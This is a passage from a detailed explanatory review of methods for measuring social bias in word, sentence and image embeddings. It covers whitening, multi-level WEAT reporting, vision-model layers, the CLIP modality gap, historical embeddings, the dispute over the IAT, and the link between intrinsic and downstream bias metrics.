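4. Rotate the result back to the original axes.

In symbols, a vector x becomes

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of dimensions varies together. After whitening, the sample has a variance of 1 in every direction. Several transformations achieve this, and the team chose the one that moves the vectors least, known as ZCA.

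The table shows each model's average cosine between random vectors before whitening, and the number of WEAT results that lost or gained significance after it. It also gives each model's rank correlation with human similarity ratings, before and after whitening, for pairs of words (WordSim-353) and sentences (STS-B). RoBERTa is a retrained variant of BERT, and the SimCSE models are versions of both with extra training that spreads sentence vectors apart.

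| Model | Average cosine | Word ratings | Sentence ratings | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.71 → 0.68 | 3 | 0 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.56 → 0.66 | 0.63 → 0.58 | 3 | 2 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.45 → 0.56 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.26 → 0.62 | 0.43 → 0.60 | 2 | 3 |
| SimCSE BERT | 0.386 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.84 → 0.79 | 1 | 3 |
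| SimCSE RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.54 → 0.53 | 0.85 → 0.81 | 2 | 1 |

Whitening brought the average cosine to 0.04 or less in every model. Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance, 10 gained it, and some changed direction. Before whitening, GPT-2 placed weapons closer than musical instruments to "pleasant" (d = −0.87), but afterwards the result reversed (d = 1.05). Its scores for maths and science, which had linked the arts with men, also reversed, although neither was significant before or after.

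A result can cross the significance threshold without changing much. SimCSE BERT's score on the first test of racial associations fell from 0.50 to 0.32 and lost significance. Other scores changed a lot but stayed significant, such as GPT-2's on the same test, which fell from 1.24 to 0.57. Overall, 29 of the 70 results crossed the threshold or changed by more than 0.5.

Eight of the 12 lost results came from the three racial tests. These tests use overlapping names, so the eight results are not independent. For GloVe and word2vec, the second and third racial tests have identical effect sizes before and after whitening. These two tests are supposed to use different pleasant and unpleasant words, so the team may have run the same test twice.

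### Is the whitened score the truer one?

Whitening probably improves GPT-2's similarity scores. Its cosine similarities had almost no relation to people's judgements of word similarity before whitening, and a reasonable one afterwards. GPT-2 also began to pass the two tests with uncontroversial answers, placing flowers closer to "pleasant" than insects, and musical instruments closer than weapons.

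The case for whitening is weaker for models whose vectors were less crowded to begin with. After whitening, Word2vec's agreement with human ratings fell slightly on both benchmarks in the table, and both SimCSE models got worse on sentences. In SimCSE RoBERTa, the association between musical instruments and pleasantness almost disappeared, with d falling from 1.47 to 0.15. That association is surely real, so whitening can remove associations that a test is supposed to find. This may be because whitening magnifies the directions in which vectors vary least, including any that are mostly noise.

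The racial results are the hardest to judge. GloVe's score on the first racial test fell from 0.95 to 0.24 after whitening. These GloVe vectors were smaller than those used in 2017, so this isn't a direct check on the original score of 1.41. Whitening may have removed a distortion, perhaps one linked to word frequency, or it may have removed part of a real association. The similarity benchmarks can't show which, because they contain mostly ordinary vocabulary, not first names.

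The correction also depends on the sample used to calculate it, and the team used only Wikipedia. For the five contextual models, they calculated the correction from whole sentences but applied it to vectors for single words, which may vary differently. They recommend publishing the whitened scores alongside the original ones, which seems sensible. The association of men with careers and women with family was significant with and without whitening in six of the seven models, so it doesn't depend much on whether the scores are whitened.

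### What a single d hides

Even in a well-behaved model, different patterns of association can produce the same d. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) proposes reporting three levels of detail. Level 1 is the usual d. Level 2 measures whether each target group, taken separately, is closer to one attribute set or the other. Level 3 gives the four average cosines behind the score, with their standard deviations.

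At level 2, each group can lean towards the first attribute set, the second, or neither, so there are nine possible patterns. The table shows six of the 2017 tests on the original GloVe vectors. A positive number means the group is closer to the first attribute set, and † marks a significant level 2 result.

| Target groups | Attribute sets | d | First group alone | Second group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
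| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 | 0.60† | −0.69† |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.21 | 1.09† | 0.94† |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 1.81 | 0.31 | −1.39† |
| Maths, arts | Male, female terms | 1.05 | 0.38 | −0.33 |
| European American, African American names (32 each) | Pleasant, unpleasant (25 words each) | 1.40 | 0.46 | −0.31 |
| European American, African American names (16 each) | Pleasant, unpleasant (8 words each) | 1.28 | 1.12† | 0.63 |

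In the age test, both young and old people's names are closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, so the result does not show that old names are associated with unpleasantness. The career result comes mainly from women's names being close to family words. Only two of the ten tests, flowers and instruments, had the pattern people tend to assume, in which each group leans significantly towards a different attribute set, and neither of those is a test of social groups.

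The label "leans towards neither" can mean that the test was too small to detect an association. Level 2 shuffles the attribute words, so it is less likely to find an association when there are few of them. The score of 0.63 for African American names isn't significant with eight words in each attribute set, while the 0.60 for flowers is significant with 25.

Level 3 shows how small the differences in similarity are. The maths and arts result has a d of 1.05, but the average cosine for maths is only 0.01 higher with male terms than with female terms, and the average for the arts is 0.01 higher with female terms. The African American names had average cosines between −0.01 and 0.02 with every attribute set, which Wolfe and colleagues attribute to a shortage of text containing those names.

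In word vectors trained on books from each decade between the 1810s and the 1990s, the effect size d for maths and arts fell to 0.07 around 1960, then rose to 1.25 in the 1990s. The rise may not mean that an old stereotype returned, because from the 1940s onwards neither maths nor the arts was significantly associated with either gender when tested separately.

In the smallest version of GPT-2, the level 3 cosines were all between 0.97 and 0.99, a clear sign of anisotropy. In the largest version they ranged from 0.18 to 0.49, and eight of the ten tests gave significant results in the expected direction. The smallest model's d for instruments and weapons was −0.20, compared with the −0.87 that Ono and colleagues found before whitening. Wolfe and colleagues put each word in the sentence "This is …", while Ono and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over up to 20 Wikipedia sentences.

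### Layers and training methods in vision models

An image network produces a different vector for a picture after each layer, so the choice of layer can affect the score. Early layers respond to simple features such as brightness and edges, and later ones to objects.

*A study on the distribution of social biases* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) ran 39 image association tests on 11 networks. All 11 used the ResNet-50 design and learned from the same images without using the labels, so they differed mainly in training method. One learned to tell how far a picture had been rotated. Others used contrastive training, which makes the embeddings of altered copies of the same picture more similar and usually makes those of different pictures less similar.

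In the last layer, the rotation network had no significant biases at the 0.01 level, while the contrastive networks had eight to 12. Networks that were better at recognising objects did not consistently have more biases.

In the early layers, by contrast, most of the biases significant at the 0.01 level appeared in all the networks, whatever their training, and many concerned skin tone or body weight. An untrained network also showed biases, as He and colleagues had found. Sirotkin and colleagues retested 13 of these biases after scrambling the pixels of the target pictures, which destroys any recognisable person or object but keeps the overall brightness and colour. Eleven of the 13 still appeared. A score from an early layer may therefore reflect the lighting in the test pictures more than the people in them.

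Counting significant biases ignores their direction. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt, 2023) also compared direction, in a newer type of network. DINO, which learns to match different views of a picture, placed European Americans closer to "pleasant" than Native Americans (d = 0.84). MAE, which learns to fill in missing parts of a picture, showed the opposite (d = −1.15), although both models were trained on the same images.

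The training images alone therefore can't explain the scores. But the scores don't show that the two networks have opposite biases, because MAE also placed insects closer to "pleasant" than flowers, with the same d of −1.15. Only one of the six networks compared clearly placed flowers closer. When a network fails that test, its scores for pleasantness are hard to interpret. All six, however, placed men closer to careers than women were, and Arab Muslims further from "pleasant" than other people.

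How bias changes across layers depends on the network. In the contrastive networks that Sirotkin and colleagues tested, biases mostly became stronger and more numerous towards the final layers. Brinkmann and colleagues found fewer biases in the later layers of networks that learn by matching views, but about the same number throughout networks that learn by reconstructing pictures. They took each network's vectors from the layer that earlier research had found best for recognising objects. This is a reasonable rule, but differences between two networks' scores may partly reflect the layers used.

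Image resolution can also affect scores. For one network, BEiT, the effect size d for young and old people fell from 1.59 to 0.45 and then to 0.01 as Brinkmann and colleagues tested versions fine-tuned on higher-resolution images.

### The gap between images and text

CLIP compares images directly with words, but its image vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions of the shared space. In a simplified example, the first two entries of each vector record its meaning, every image vector has an extra 5 in the third entry, and every text vector has an extra 5 in the fourth.

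- A photograph of a dog (1, 0, 5, 0) and the word "dog" (1, 0, 0, 5): 1 / 26 = 0.04
- A photograph of a dog (1, 0, 5, 0) and a photograph of a car (0, 1, 5, 0): 25 / 26 = 0.96

The dog image has a much higher similarity score with the car image than with the word "dog". CLIP can still choose the right label because it only needs the correct word to score highest, and "dog" scores higher than "car" (0.04 against 0).

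The gap between image and text embeddings makes some bias tests unreliable but has little effect on others. If both target sets are photographs and both attribute sets are words, every cosine compares an image with a text, so most of the gap's effect cancels out. If a researcher represented "pleasant" with pictures and "unpleasant" with words, every photograph would score as pleasant. The gap also weakens the claim from the Text-to-Image Association Test that Stable Diffusion amplifies bias, because the test compared a cosine difference between texts with one between images.

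When Wolfe and colleagues tested CLIP, the average cosines between pictures and words were all between 0.12 and 0.18. Because these averages are so close together, a slight change in wording can reverse a result. With single words, White faces were closer to "pleasant" than Black faces were (d = 1.05). With each word placed in the phrase "a picture that brings to mind …", Black faces were closer (d = −1.20). Both results were significant, although none of the average cosines changed by more than about 0.01. Both groups were closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones in both tests.

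### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned versions

A narrower question is whether further training has made a particular model more biased. Fine-tuning can distort the whole space of vectors, so a change in a SEAT score might reflect the distortion. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, proposed describing each sentence by its position relative to other sentences:

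1. Choose 1,000 neutral sentences as anchors.
2. In each model, replace a sentence's vector with a list of its cosines with the 1,000 anchors.
3. Measure how far the lists for a social group are from those for positive sentences ("This person is trustworthy") and negative ones.
4. Subtract the original model's result from the fine-tuned model's.

A negative result means the group has moved towards the negative sentences. The third step uses straight-line distance, which compares two lists entry by entry, so a component that raises all the cosines equally cancels out.

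The team fine-tuned versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma on harmless and harmful text, and blended the two versions of each model in different proportions. They checked the scores against three benchmarks of what the models write. In 15 of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and training method, lower scores went with more biased or harmful output, with correlations as strong as −0.84. Two of the three exceptions involved Gemma, the smallest model. On the two benchmarks where the team compared the method with SEAT in detail for Llama, the method was better at separating the more biased versions from the rest. It had no consistent advantage on the third.

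The method is better at detecting a change than at measuring its size. Across 21 new versions of Llama trained on different mixtures, the score jumped as the share of harmful text rose from 0% to 10%, then levelled off. The method doesn't reliably identify which groups are affected, and part of the change may come from how readily a model refuses a request. It also can't rank Llama against Gemma, because each score is a change from a reference model. A model that was biased from the start and stayed that way would score zero.

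## Does a sound score describe the text, society or people's attitudes?

A sound score describes the training text most directly, although the training method also affects it. Word vectors also track facts about society, such as which jobs employ more women, but they match people's stereotypes about those jobs more closely. There is much less evidence that the vectors measure the attitudes of any particular population, and psychologists disagree about what the IAT measures.

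### A record of the text

To test whether word vectors exaggerate an association in the text, a researcher has to measure it on the same scale in both. RIPA, the dot-product measure that Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed as a replacement for WEAT, has an exact counterpart in raw text, which cosine similarity lacks. RIPA scores a word against the difference between two attribute vectors, such as those for "woman" and "man", or against the main direction that several such differences share.

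Suppose the vectors come from skip-gram, the form of word2vec that learns by predicting a word's neighbours, and that they reproduce the text's statistics perfectly. For a word w and a pair of attribute words x and y, RIPA then equals

k × log( p(w | x) / p(w | y) )

where p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x, and k depends on the pair but not on w. If "nurse" made up four in every 10,000 words near "woman" and one in every 10,000 near "man", the ratio would be 4 and its logarithm 1.39. If it were equally common near both, the ratio would be 1 and the logarithm 0. Counting words therefore gives the score that perfect vectors would have, and any difference from the real score comes from the training.

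Ethayarajh and colleagues made this comparison with skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, averaging over ten pairs such as "she" and "he". The table gives the average strength of the gender association, regardless of direction, for three kinds of words.

| Kind of word | Number of words | In the text | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition, such as "queen" | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
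| Stereotyped, such as "nurse" | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Neutral, chosen at random | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The text values depend on two constants that the team had to estimate. A bad estimate would multiply the values for all three kinds of words by about the same factor, so it can't explain why the values grew for only two kinds.

The amplification is an average, and individual words varied a lot. Negative scores mean that a word leans female. "Nurse" went from −0.190 in the text to −1.047 in the vectors. "Doctor" also leaned slightly female in the text, at −0.135, but was closer to neutral in the vectors. "Architect" went from slightly female to slightly male.

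Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to second-order co-occurrence. "King" and "man" share many neighbouring words, which pulls their vectors together, but the formula for the text counts only how often the two words appear near each other. Whether the vectors exaggerate therefore depends partly on what counts as being in the text. The shared neighbours are in Wikipedia too, and if they count, some of the amplification accurately reflects it.

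Apsel and Jones (2025), in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, measured the two kinds of co-occurrence separately. They reran the ten 2017 tests on 67 million tokens of web text without training any vectors. In one version they replaced the cosine with a measure of how often two words occur together, and in the other with a measure of how many strong neighbours they share. Nine of the ten associations were significant in the first version and five in the second. The link between mental illness and impermanence was not significant in the first version but was strong in the second. Every association was significant in at least one version, so all ten can be found without GloVe.

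The counts also show where some of the scores come from. Men's names occurred about equally with career and family words, while women's names occurred much more with family words. In the largest racial test, White names scored higher than Black names with both pleasant and unpleasant words, and the gap was wider for pleasant words. This may be partly because Black names are rarer. The measure gives any two words a score of zero if they appear together less often than chance predicts, and in a fairly small corpus a rare name may never appear near most of the words on the lists.

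#### Training data in 131 CLIP models

If scores record the training data, they should change when the data change. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models. The models had between 102 million and 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were trained on 26 different datasets of images and captions. All the tests measured pleasantness. Some compared flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons, and the rest compared groups by race, gender or age.

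The team used a regression to separate the effects of dataset choice, dataset size, model design and model size. Only dataset choice had a significant effect. They compared each family of datasets with CC12M, whose creators had replaced people's names in the captions with the word "person". Effect sizes were 0.61 higher for models trained on DFN, whose creators had used a neural network to select the image-caption pairs most likely to produce an accurate model. For seven other families, effect sizes were between 0.31 and 0.40 higher.

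Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering data for accuracy tends to worsen social bias. Their regression can't establish this, because it combines the social tests with the tests of flowers and instruments. Models with higher scores on those two uncontroversial tests were more accurate on a set of 35 standard image tasks, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.82. Filtered data may therefore raise the average score largely by making models associate flowers with pleasantness more reliably.

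The social tests had no such consistent link with accuracy. For race, the correlation was 0.35 when the test used only images, but most of the other correlations for race and age were not significant. For gender, two of the four correlations were negative (−0.51 and −0.27). The team had treated a closer association between women and "pleasant" as the expected direction, so in those two cases the more accurate models tended to associate "pleasant" more with men, relative to women, than the less accurate models did.

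All 131 models use CLIP's training method, so the study shows that data matter more than other factors when the method stays the same. The contrasts between DINO and MAE and between GloVe and word2vec showed that changing the method can matter just as much.

### A record of society

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) compared word vectors with a century of US census data. They used separate vectors for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, built from books and other historical texts. For each occupation, they measured the straight-line distances from its vector to the average vectors for female and male words, then subtracted one distance from the other. Their scores are not effect sizes like WEAT's, though they report that the measure agrees closely with alternatives.

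In modern vectors from Google News, the scores accounted for 50% of the variation in women's relative share of different jobs in 2015. The link was weaker in the historical vectors, where the scores accounted for as little as 12% of the variation in some decades. But the link was fairly consistent over time, so a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in any decade. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average occupation moved closer to female words as more women entered these jobs.

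Ethnicity was harder to measure. The team used surnames to represent each group, and the scores accounted for 28% of the variation in the share of Hispanic workers and 6.5% for Asian workers. The team left out Black Americans because they share too many surnames with White Americans.

#### Fact or prejudice?

GloVe's gender scores and Sora's videos also follow employment figures closely, so the scores may reflect who holds which jobs. A newspaper might link "nurse" with "she" because most of the nurses it interviews are women, or because its writers assume that any nurse is a woman. Either way, the same words appear together, so the vectors can't show which explanation is right.

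To separate the two, Garg and colleagues used ratings from online workers, who had judged how strongly people associate each occupation with men or women. For the occupations with both kinds of data, the ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the scores and the employment figures for 45%. The team then calculated how far each job's score and rating differed from the values predicted by its share of women. The two sets of differences had a correlation of 0.81. Jobs that people associate with women more than the employment figures predict therefore tend to have vectors that are also more female than predicted.

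In a preprint of the same study, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) put the ratings and the employment figures into one regression. The ratings remained strongly linked to the scores, while the employment figures no longer added anything significant.

The vectors therefore contain information about both the workforce and stereotypes, and they fit the stereotypes better. That fit does not measure prejudice, because the workers judged whether an occupation is stereotypically male or female, which someone can do accurately while rejecting the stereotype. An association that matches employment figures can still be harmful. Most nurses are women, but a hiring program that ranked a man lower for that reason would treat him unfairly.

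The historical vectors also leaned towards men. In every decade, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to male words. Writers may have treated men as the default worker, but word frequency could also be the cause, since it produced a male lean even in shuffled text. In the Google News vectors, the lean towards men was very small.

#### How stereotypes change

Garg and colleagues also compared their vectors with old surveys of stereotypes. In studies from 1977 and 1990, participants rated how strongly they associated 230 adjectives with men or women. The vectors from the matching decades agreed only weakly with these ratings, sharing as little as about 10% of the variation. In surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969, Princeton students said which traits they thought applied to Chinese people. Their answers accounted for 15% of the variation in the vectors' scores. Changes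 in the answers between 1933 and 1969 accounted for 47% of the variation in how the scores changed, which is better evidence that vectors can reflect a shift in attitudes.

The adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" in 1910, and "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990. For women, the largest change in associated adjectives came between the 1960s and 1970s, which the team links to the women's movement. That explanation is plausible, but a century has enough major events that most large changes will fall near one.

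Other research suggests that the pleasantness of stereotypes changes less than their content. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* (2024) measured the negativity of words associated with 58 stigmatised groups in books from 1900 to 2000 and found no meaningful trend in the average across groups. This doesn't contradict the changes that Garg and colleagues found for Asian Americans, because an average can stay level while negativity rises for some groups and falls for others.

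In *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022) looked for change and stability in 850 billion words of books, covering 14 groups and 600 traits. In a separate study of 115 years of text, Charlesworth and other colleagues examined the traits and their underlying meaning. Charlesworth says in Kellogg Insight's *How have social stereotypes changed over the last century* that society can appear to make progress while "hidden messages" persist.

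A score can also change because the use of a phrase changes. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study by Rodman of *New York Times* articles with "equality" in the headline. The words "social" and "equality" moved apart between 1855 and 1955. This matched the decline of "social equality" as a euphemism in discussions of racial segregation, rather than a loss of interest by the newspaper in equality between social groups.

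### A record of attitudes

If scores measure attitudes, they should agree with the attitudes of the people who wrote the text, or at least with those of people who live in the same places. Van Loon and colleagues tested this by comparing US metropolitan areas, and the link between WEAT and IAT scores disappeared once they controlled for name frequency.

Most areas had too few Twitter posts to train good vectors, so the team first trained a model on posts from every area, then continued training a separate copy for each area on 500,000 of its posts. They did this five times and averaged the scores. The IAT results came from visitors to Project Implicit, a website where anyone can take the test.

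The table shows how strongly WEAT scores correlate with two measures of anti-Black attitudes, and how much of each correlation remains under different controls. The second measure is how much warmer people said they felt towards White Americans than Black Americans.

| Controls | IAT | Reported warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Poverty, education, population, rural households and region | 0.22 | 0.14 |
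| Share of residents who are Black | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Frequency of Black names relative to White names | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The usual social and economic controls barely affected the link with the IAT, so with those controls alone it would have seemed robust. But controlling for name frequency could remove part of a real link. If living near Black people affects both how often White residents mention them and how they feel about them, name frequency and attitudes would be connected for reasons unrelated to vector geometry.

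Across areas, average IAT scores and average reported warmth had a correlation of 0.89, which makes the two measures nearly interchangeable. Even a strong link with the IAT therefore wouldn't show that the vectors pick up attitudes people are unwilling or unable to report. Most of the people who wrote the posts also didn't take the test.

#### Do readers notice the same associations?

In *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers of a text notice the associations that vectors pick up from it. They used 697,913 German news articles and chose Italians as the target group because coverage of them was fairly balanced.

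1. They collected pairs of sentences that linked Italians to admiration or fear only indirectly. For example, one sentence mentioned an Italian actor and another praised an actor's admirable performance. A control set had no such links.
2. They removed all mentions of Italians from the articles, added one of the three sets and trained GloVe vectors on the result. They repeated this 100 times for each set.
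3. They asked 1,937 people to read 50 sentences from one of the sets and rate how the sentences portrayed Italians.

The typical vector score leaned towards admiration for the admiration set and towards fear for the fear set, and the control set fell in between. Readers' ratings mostly followed the same pattern. The set they read accounted for 20% of the variation in how positive they found the portrayal, 21% for admiration and 16% for fear. Contrary to prediction, the admiration sentences did not make Italians seem less frightening than the control sentences did.

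The result is encouraging, but the fear set may have made the portrayal of Italians seem worse just by being gloomier overall. Half its sentences used words for fear without mentioning Italians, while the control set had no such words. This might have influenced readers even if they never connected the two sentences in a pair. The team also had too few fearful sentences about Italians, so they took sentences about Spanish people and changed the nationality.

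The participants rated how the text portrayed Italians, not their own feelings about them. The experiment therefore supports reading a score as a description of what a text conveys, as Müller and colleagues do. They stress that the experiment validates only one application, and that other groups and newer models need their own tests.

### What does the IAT itself measure?

Agreement with the IAT would be evidence about attitudes only if the IAT measures attitudes. Schimmack (2021) argues in *Invalid Claims about the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* that there is no good evidence that the IAT measures anything different from what people say when asked directly.

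Schimmack's argument rests on data from people who took several direct and indirect tests of the same attitudes. He used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that separates what the tests have in common from the errors in each one. Scores on the IAT and on questionnaires often correlate only weakly, which many researchers take as a sign of two kinds of attitude. In his analysis, the underlying attitudes are almost the same once the errors are removed. He estimates that only about 20% of the variation in race IAT scores reflects the attitude the test is supposed to measure.

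Researchers disagree about whether the IAT helps predict behaviour beyond what people say when asked directly. Its defenders cite a 2019 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, by Kurdi and colleagues. According to Schimmack, the results imply that an IAT with no random error would explain about 2% of the variation in behaviour beyond what direct questions explain, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14. Real IATs have random error, and if it made up half the variation in scores, the 2% would fall to about 1%.

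Schimmack thinks even 2% may be too high. The meta-analysis did not correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more often than negative ones. It also included some very small studies, one of which compared IAT scores with brain activity in 12 people.

He found similar problems in eight studies that used IATs about death or suicide to predict suicide attempts. Five reported a significant result, although studies of their size had, on average, only a 42% chance of finding one. He takes this as a sign that some unsuccessful studies were never published.

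Two groups of researchers published replies, which Schimmack describes in his response. Vianello and Bar-Anan, who had collected the data he used, fitted a different statistical model in which implicit attitudes to race and politics did improve predictions. Schimmack answers that his model is simpler, fits the data better and has fewer unexplained results.

Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham replied to Schimmack that his findings are compatible with how many researchers already think about implicit attitudes. They say that plenty of evidence shows direct and indirect measures differ, and that attitudes arise from the interaction between a person and a situation. If they are right about situations, a score that changes from one day to the next isn't necessarily wrong. Schimmack, however, points to a study that tested more than 3,000 medical students three times over six years. He sees very little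 variation in the results that is specific to each occasion.

This dispute is mostly about differences between individuals. Caliskan and colleagues compared their vectors with average results from groups of people, where much of the random error cancels out. The average can reflect a real association even if one person's score poorly predicts what that person will do. But if Schimmack is right, a test of word vectors that matched the IAT perfectly would reveal little that a questionnaire couldn't.

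The IAT's creators have also described it more cautiously over time. In 2013, Banaji and Greenwald called it a window into a part of the mind that questions can't reach. In 2020, they and their coauthors wrote that it measures "the strengths of associations among concepts". This description fits word vectors more easily, because an association between concepts can come from common knowledge, without anyone disliking a group.

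Apsel and Jones say that their word counts support the theory that implicit biases reflect patterns in people's surroundings rather than personal attitudes. The counts show that text contains patterns people could learn. To show that people do learn them from text, researchers would have to measure what people read and how their associations change.

### Does similarity measure the concept or the topic?

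Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Proxy Presumption* that researchers too often label a similarity score as a social concept, such as bias or creativity, without checking that it measures that concept. A text's vector also reflects its topic, style, length and author. Cosine similarity combines all of these, so two texts can score as similar for reasons unrelated to the concept.

Suppose the first entry in a vector records whether an article is favourable to immigrants, and the other two record its topic.

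- A favourable article about sport (1, 3, 0) and an unfavourable one about sport (−1, 3, 0): 8 / 10 = 0.8
- A favourable article about sport (1, 3, 0) and a favourable one about crime (1, 0, 3): 1 / 10 = 0.1

The articles that disagree about immigrants look far more alike than the ones that agree, because the topic entries are larger.

In a real model, no single entry is reserved for the attitude. Li and colleagues give a proof based on rotation. Suppose many texts are plotted on a graph with attitude on one axis and topic on the other, and they form a round cloud. Rotating the axes leaves the cloud looking the same, but each new axis mixes attitude with topic. Training a model on the texts alone therefore can't identify the original axes. The proof shows why researchers need outside evidence that a score is right, but it assumes an idealised cloud spread equally in every direction, so it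 doesn't show that any particular score is wrong.

WEAT's double comparison partly solves the problem. If a name's topic brings it equally close to the pleasant and unpleasant words, the effect cancels out. But the effect remains when the attribute words have a topic of their own, as "jail" and "poverty" do.

Li and colleagues suggest either removing unwanted information before or during training, or subtracting a baseline score. For the baseline, a language model rewrites each text to remove the concept while keeping the topic, and the researcher subtracts the rewritten text's score from the original's. The subtraction works only if the rewriting changes nothing besides the concept.

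They also propose five checks. The last column of the table applies each one to association tests.

| Check | What the researcher does | Example for an association test |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Makes small, reasonable changes to the method and compares the scores | Use a similar model or reword the sentences |
| Agreement | Compares the scores with an independent measure of the same concept | Ask readers how the text portrays each group |
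| Separation from other features | Tests whether topic or style predicts the score, and whether the score adds anything beyond them | Control for how often each name appears |
| Known groups | Checks that clear high and low cases get different scores | Compare flowers with insects |
| Prediction | Tests whether the scores predict outcomes they should, and fail to predict outcomes they shouldn't | Compare the scores with a system's decisions |

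They consider stability and separation the minimum for a sound score, and tested a score for gratitude in online comments on both. The score was fairly stable across eight versions of the method. However, a measure of the comments' topics predicted 78% of its variation, which looks like a serious failure of separation. The score still slightly improved predictions of which comments people had labelled as grateful.

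The example also shows a problem with the separation check. The topic measure came from the words in the comments, which presumably included "thanks". That word is the most obvious sign of gratitude, so it belongs to both the concept and the topic. Words about poverty or crime create the same problem in a racial association test. A researcher has to decide which associations count as bias before using statistical controls to remove the rest.

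Li and colleagues then looked for such checks in 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed computational measures of social concepts. Eleven gave good evidence of stability. Only one fully showed agreement with an independent measure, and only one showed that its scores predicted an outside outcome. None fully separated its concept from features such as topic and style, although 11 made a partial attempt.

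## Do scores predict unequal performance in language systems trained for a task?

Scores have sometimes predicted unequal performance, but only when the association test used the same words as the task and success at the task depended on how the system linked those words. With the standard word lists, the correlation has usually been close to zero.

Language systems trained for a task take embeddings as input and learn from labelled examples, such as tweets that people have marked as hateful or harmless. Unequal performance can therefore come from the embeddings, the examples or both.

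In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) compared WEAT scores with unequal performance across hundreds of trained models. They counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or SEAT, but knew of no research confirming that lower scores lead to fairer systems.

### Precision and recall gaps

Precision is the share of flagged items that the system should have flagged. Recall is the share of items the system should have flagged that it did flag. The table gives invented counts for a hate-speech filter.

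| | Tweets about men | Tweets about women |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Hateful, missed | 20 | 40 |
| Harmless, flagged | 20 | 15 |
| Harmless, left alone | 880 | 885 |
| Precision | 80/100 = 0.80 | 60/75 = 0.80 |
| Recall | 80/100 = 0.80 | 60/100 = 0.60 |

The precision gap is 0, because a flagged tweet is equally likely to be hateful in both columns. The recall gap is 0.20, because the filter misses 40% of the hate aimed at women and 20% of the hate aimed at men. Either gap can do harm, since low recall leaves a group exposed to abuse and low precision means that many of the tweets the filter removes are harmless.

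Researchers often combine the two measures into F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here F1 is 0.80 for men and 0.69 for women, a gap of 0.11.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call equal recall "equality of opportunity" and equal precision "predictive parity". In their appendix, they define predictive parity by false-positive rates (the share of harmless items that a system flags), but in their experiments they measure precision. Precision can be equal when false-positive rates differ, as in the table, where the rates are 2.2% and 1.7%.

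Their other task was pronoun resolution, in which a system works out whom a pronoun refers to. They used WinoBias, a set of test sentences about 40 occupations. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician, which fits the stereotype that physicians are men. The reversed version replaces "he" with "she". The bias score is the system's precision or recall on the stereotyped versions minus the same measure on the reversed versions.

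### Pushing word vectors towards more or less bias

A correlation needs many sets of vectors with different amounts of bias, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made their own:

1. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors, on Wikipedia for pronoun resolution and on tweets for hate speech.
2. They pushed the associations up or down. One method removed up to 5% of the training text. Deleting sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens a stereotype, and deleting the same sentence with "he" strengthens it. The other method moved the finished vectors, for example by pulling "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst".
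3. They calculated WEAT's effect size for the new vectors.
4. They trained a system on those vectors, without letting the training alter them, and measured its precision and recall gaps.
5. They repeated this many times and checked whether the effect sizes and the gaps rose and fell together.

For English, they used the three gender tests from 2017, which cover careers and family, maths and arts, and science and arts. They replaced the names in the career test with words such as "man" and "she" because WinoBias contains no names.

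The team had to write new tests for Spanish. Spanish nouns have a grammatical gender, and words that share one tend to lie closer together. Nearly all the nouns for maths, science and the arts in the existing translation were feminine, so the team balanced the lists with pairs such as "científico" and "científica". They also wrote a test of bias against migrants, but its names came from a study of which names people consider upper or lower class, so it measures class at least as directly as migration.

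The table summarises the correlations between WEAT scores and performance gaps.

| Task and type of bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English pronouns, gender | Moderate and positive for precision and recall | None |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate and negative for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision in some conditions | Positive for recall with one method of changing bias |

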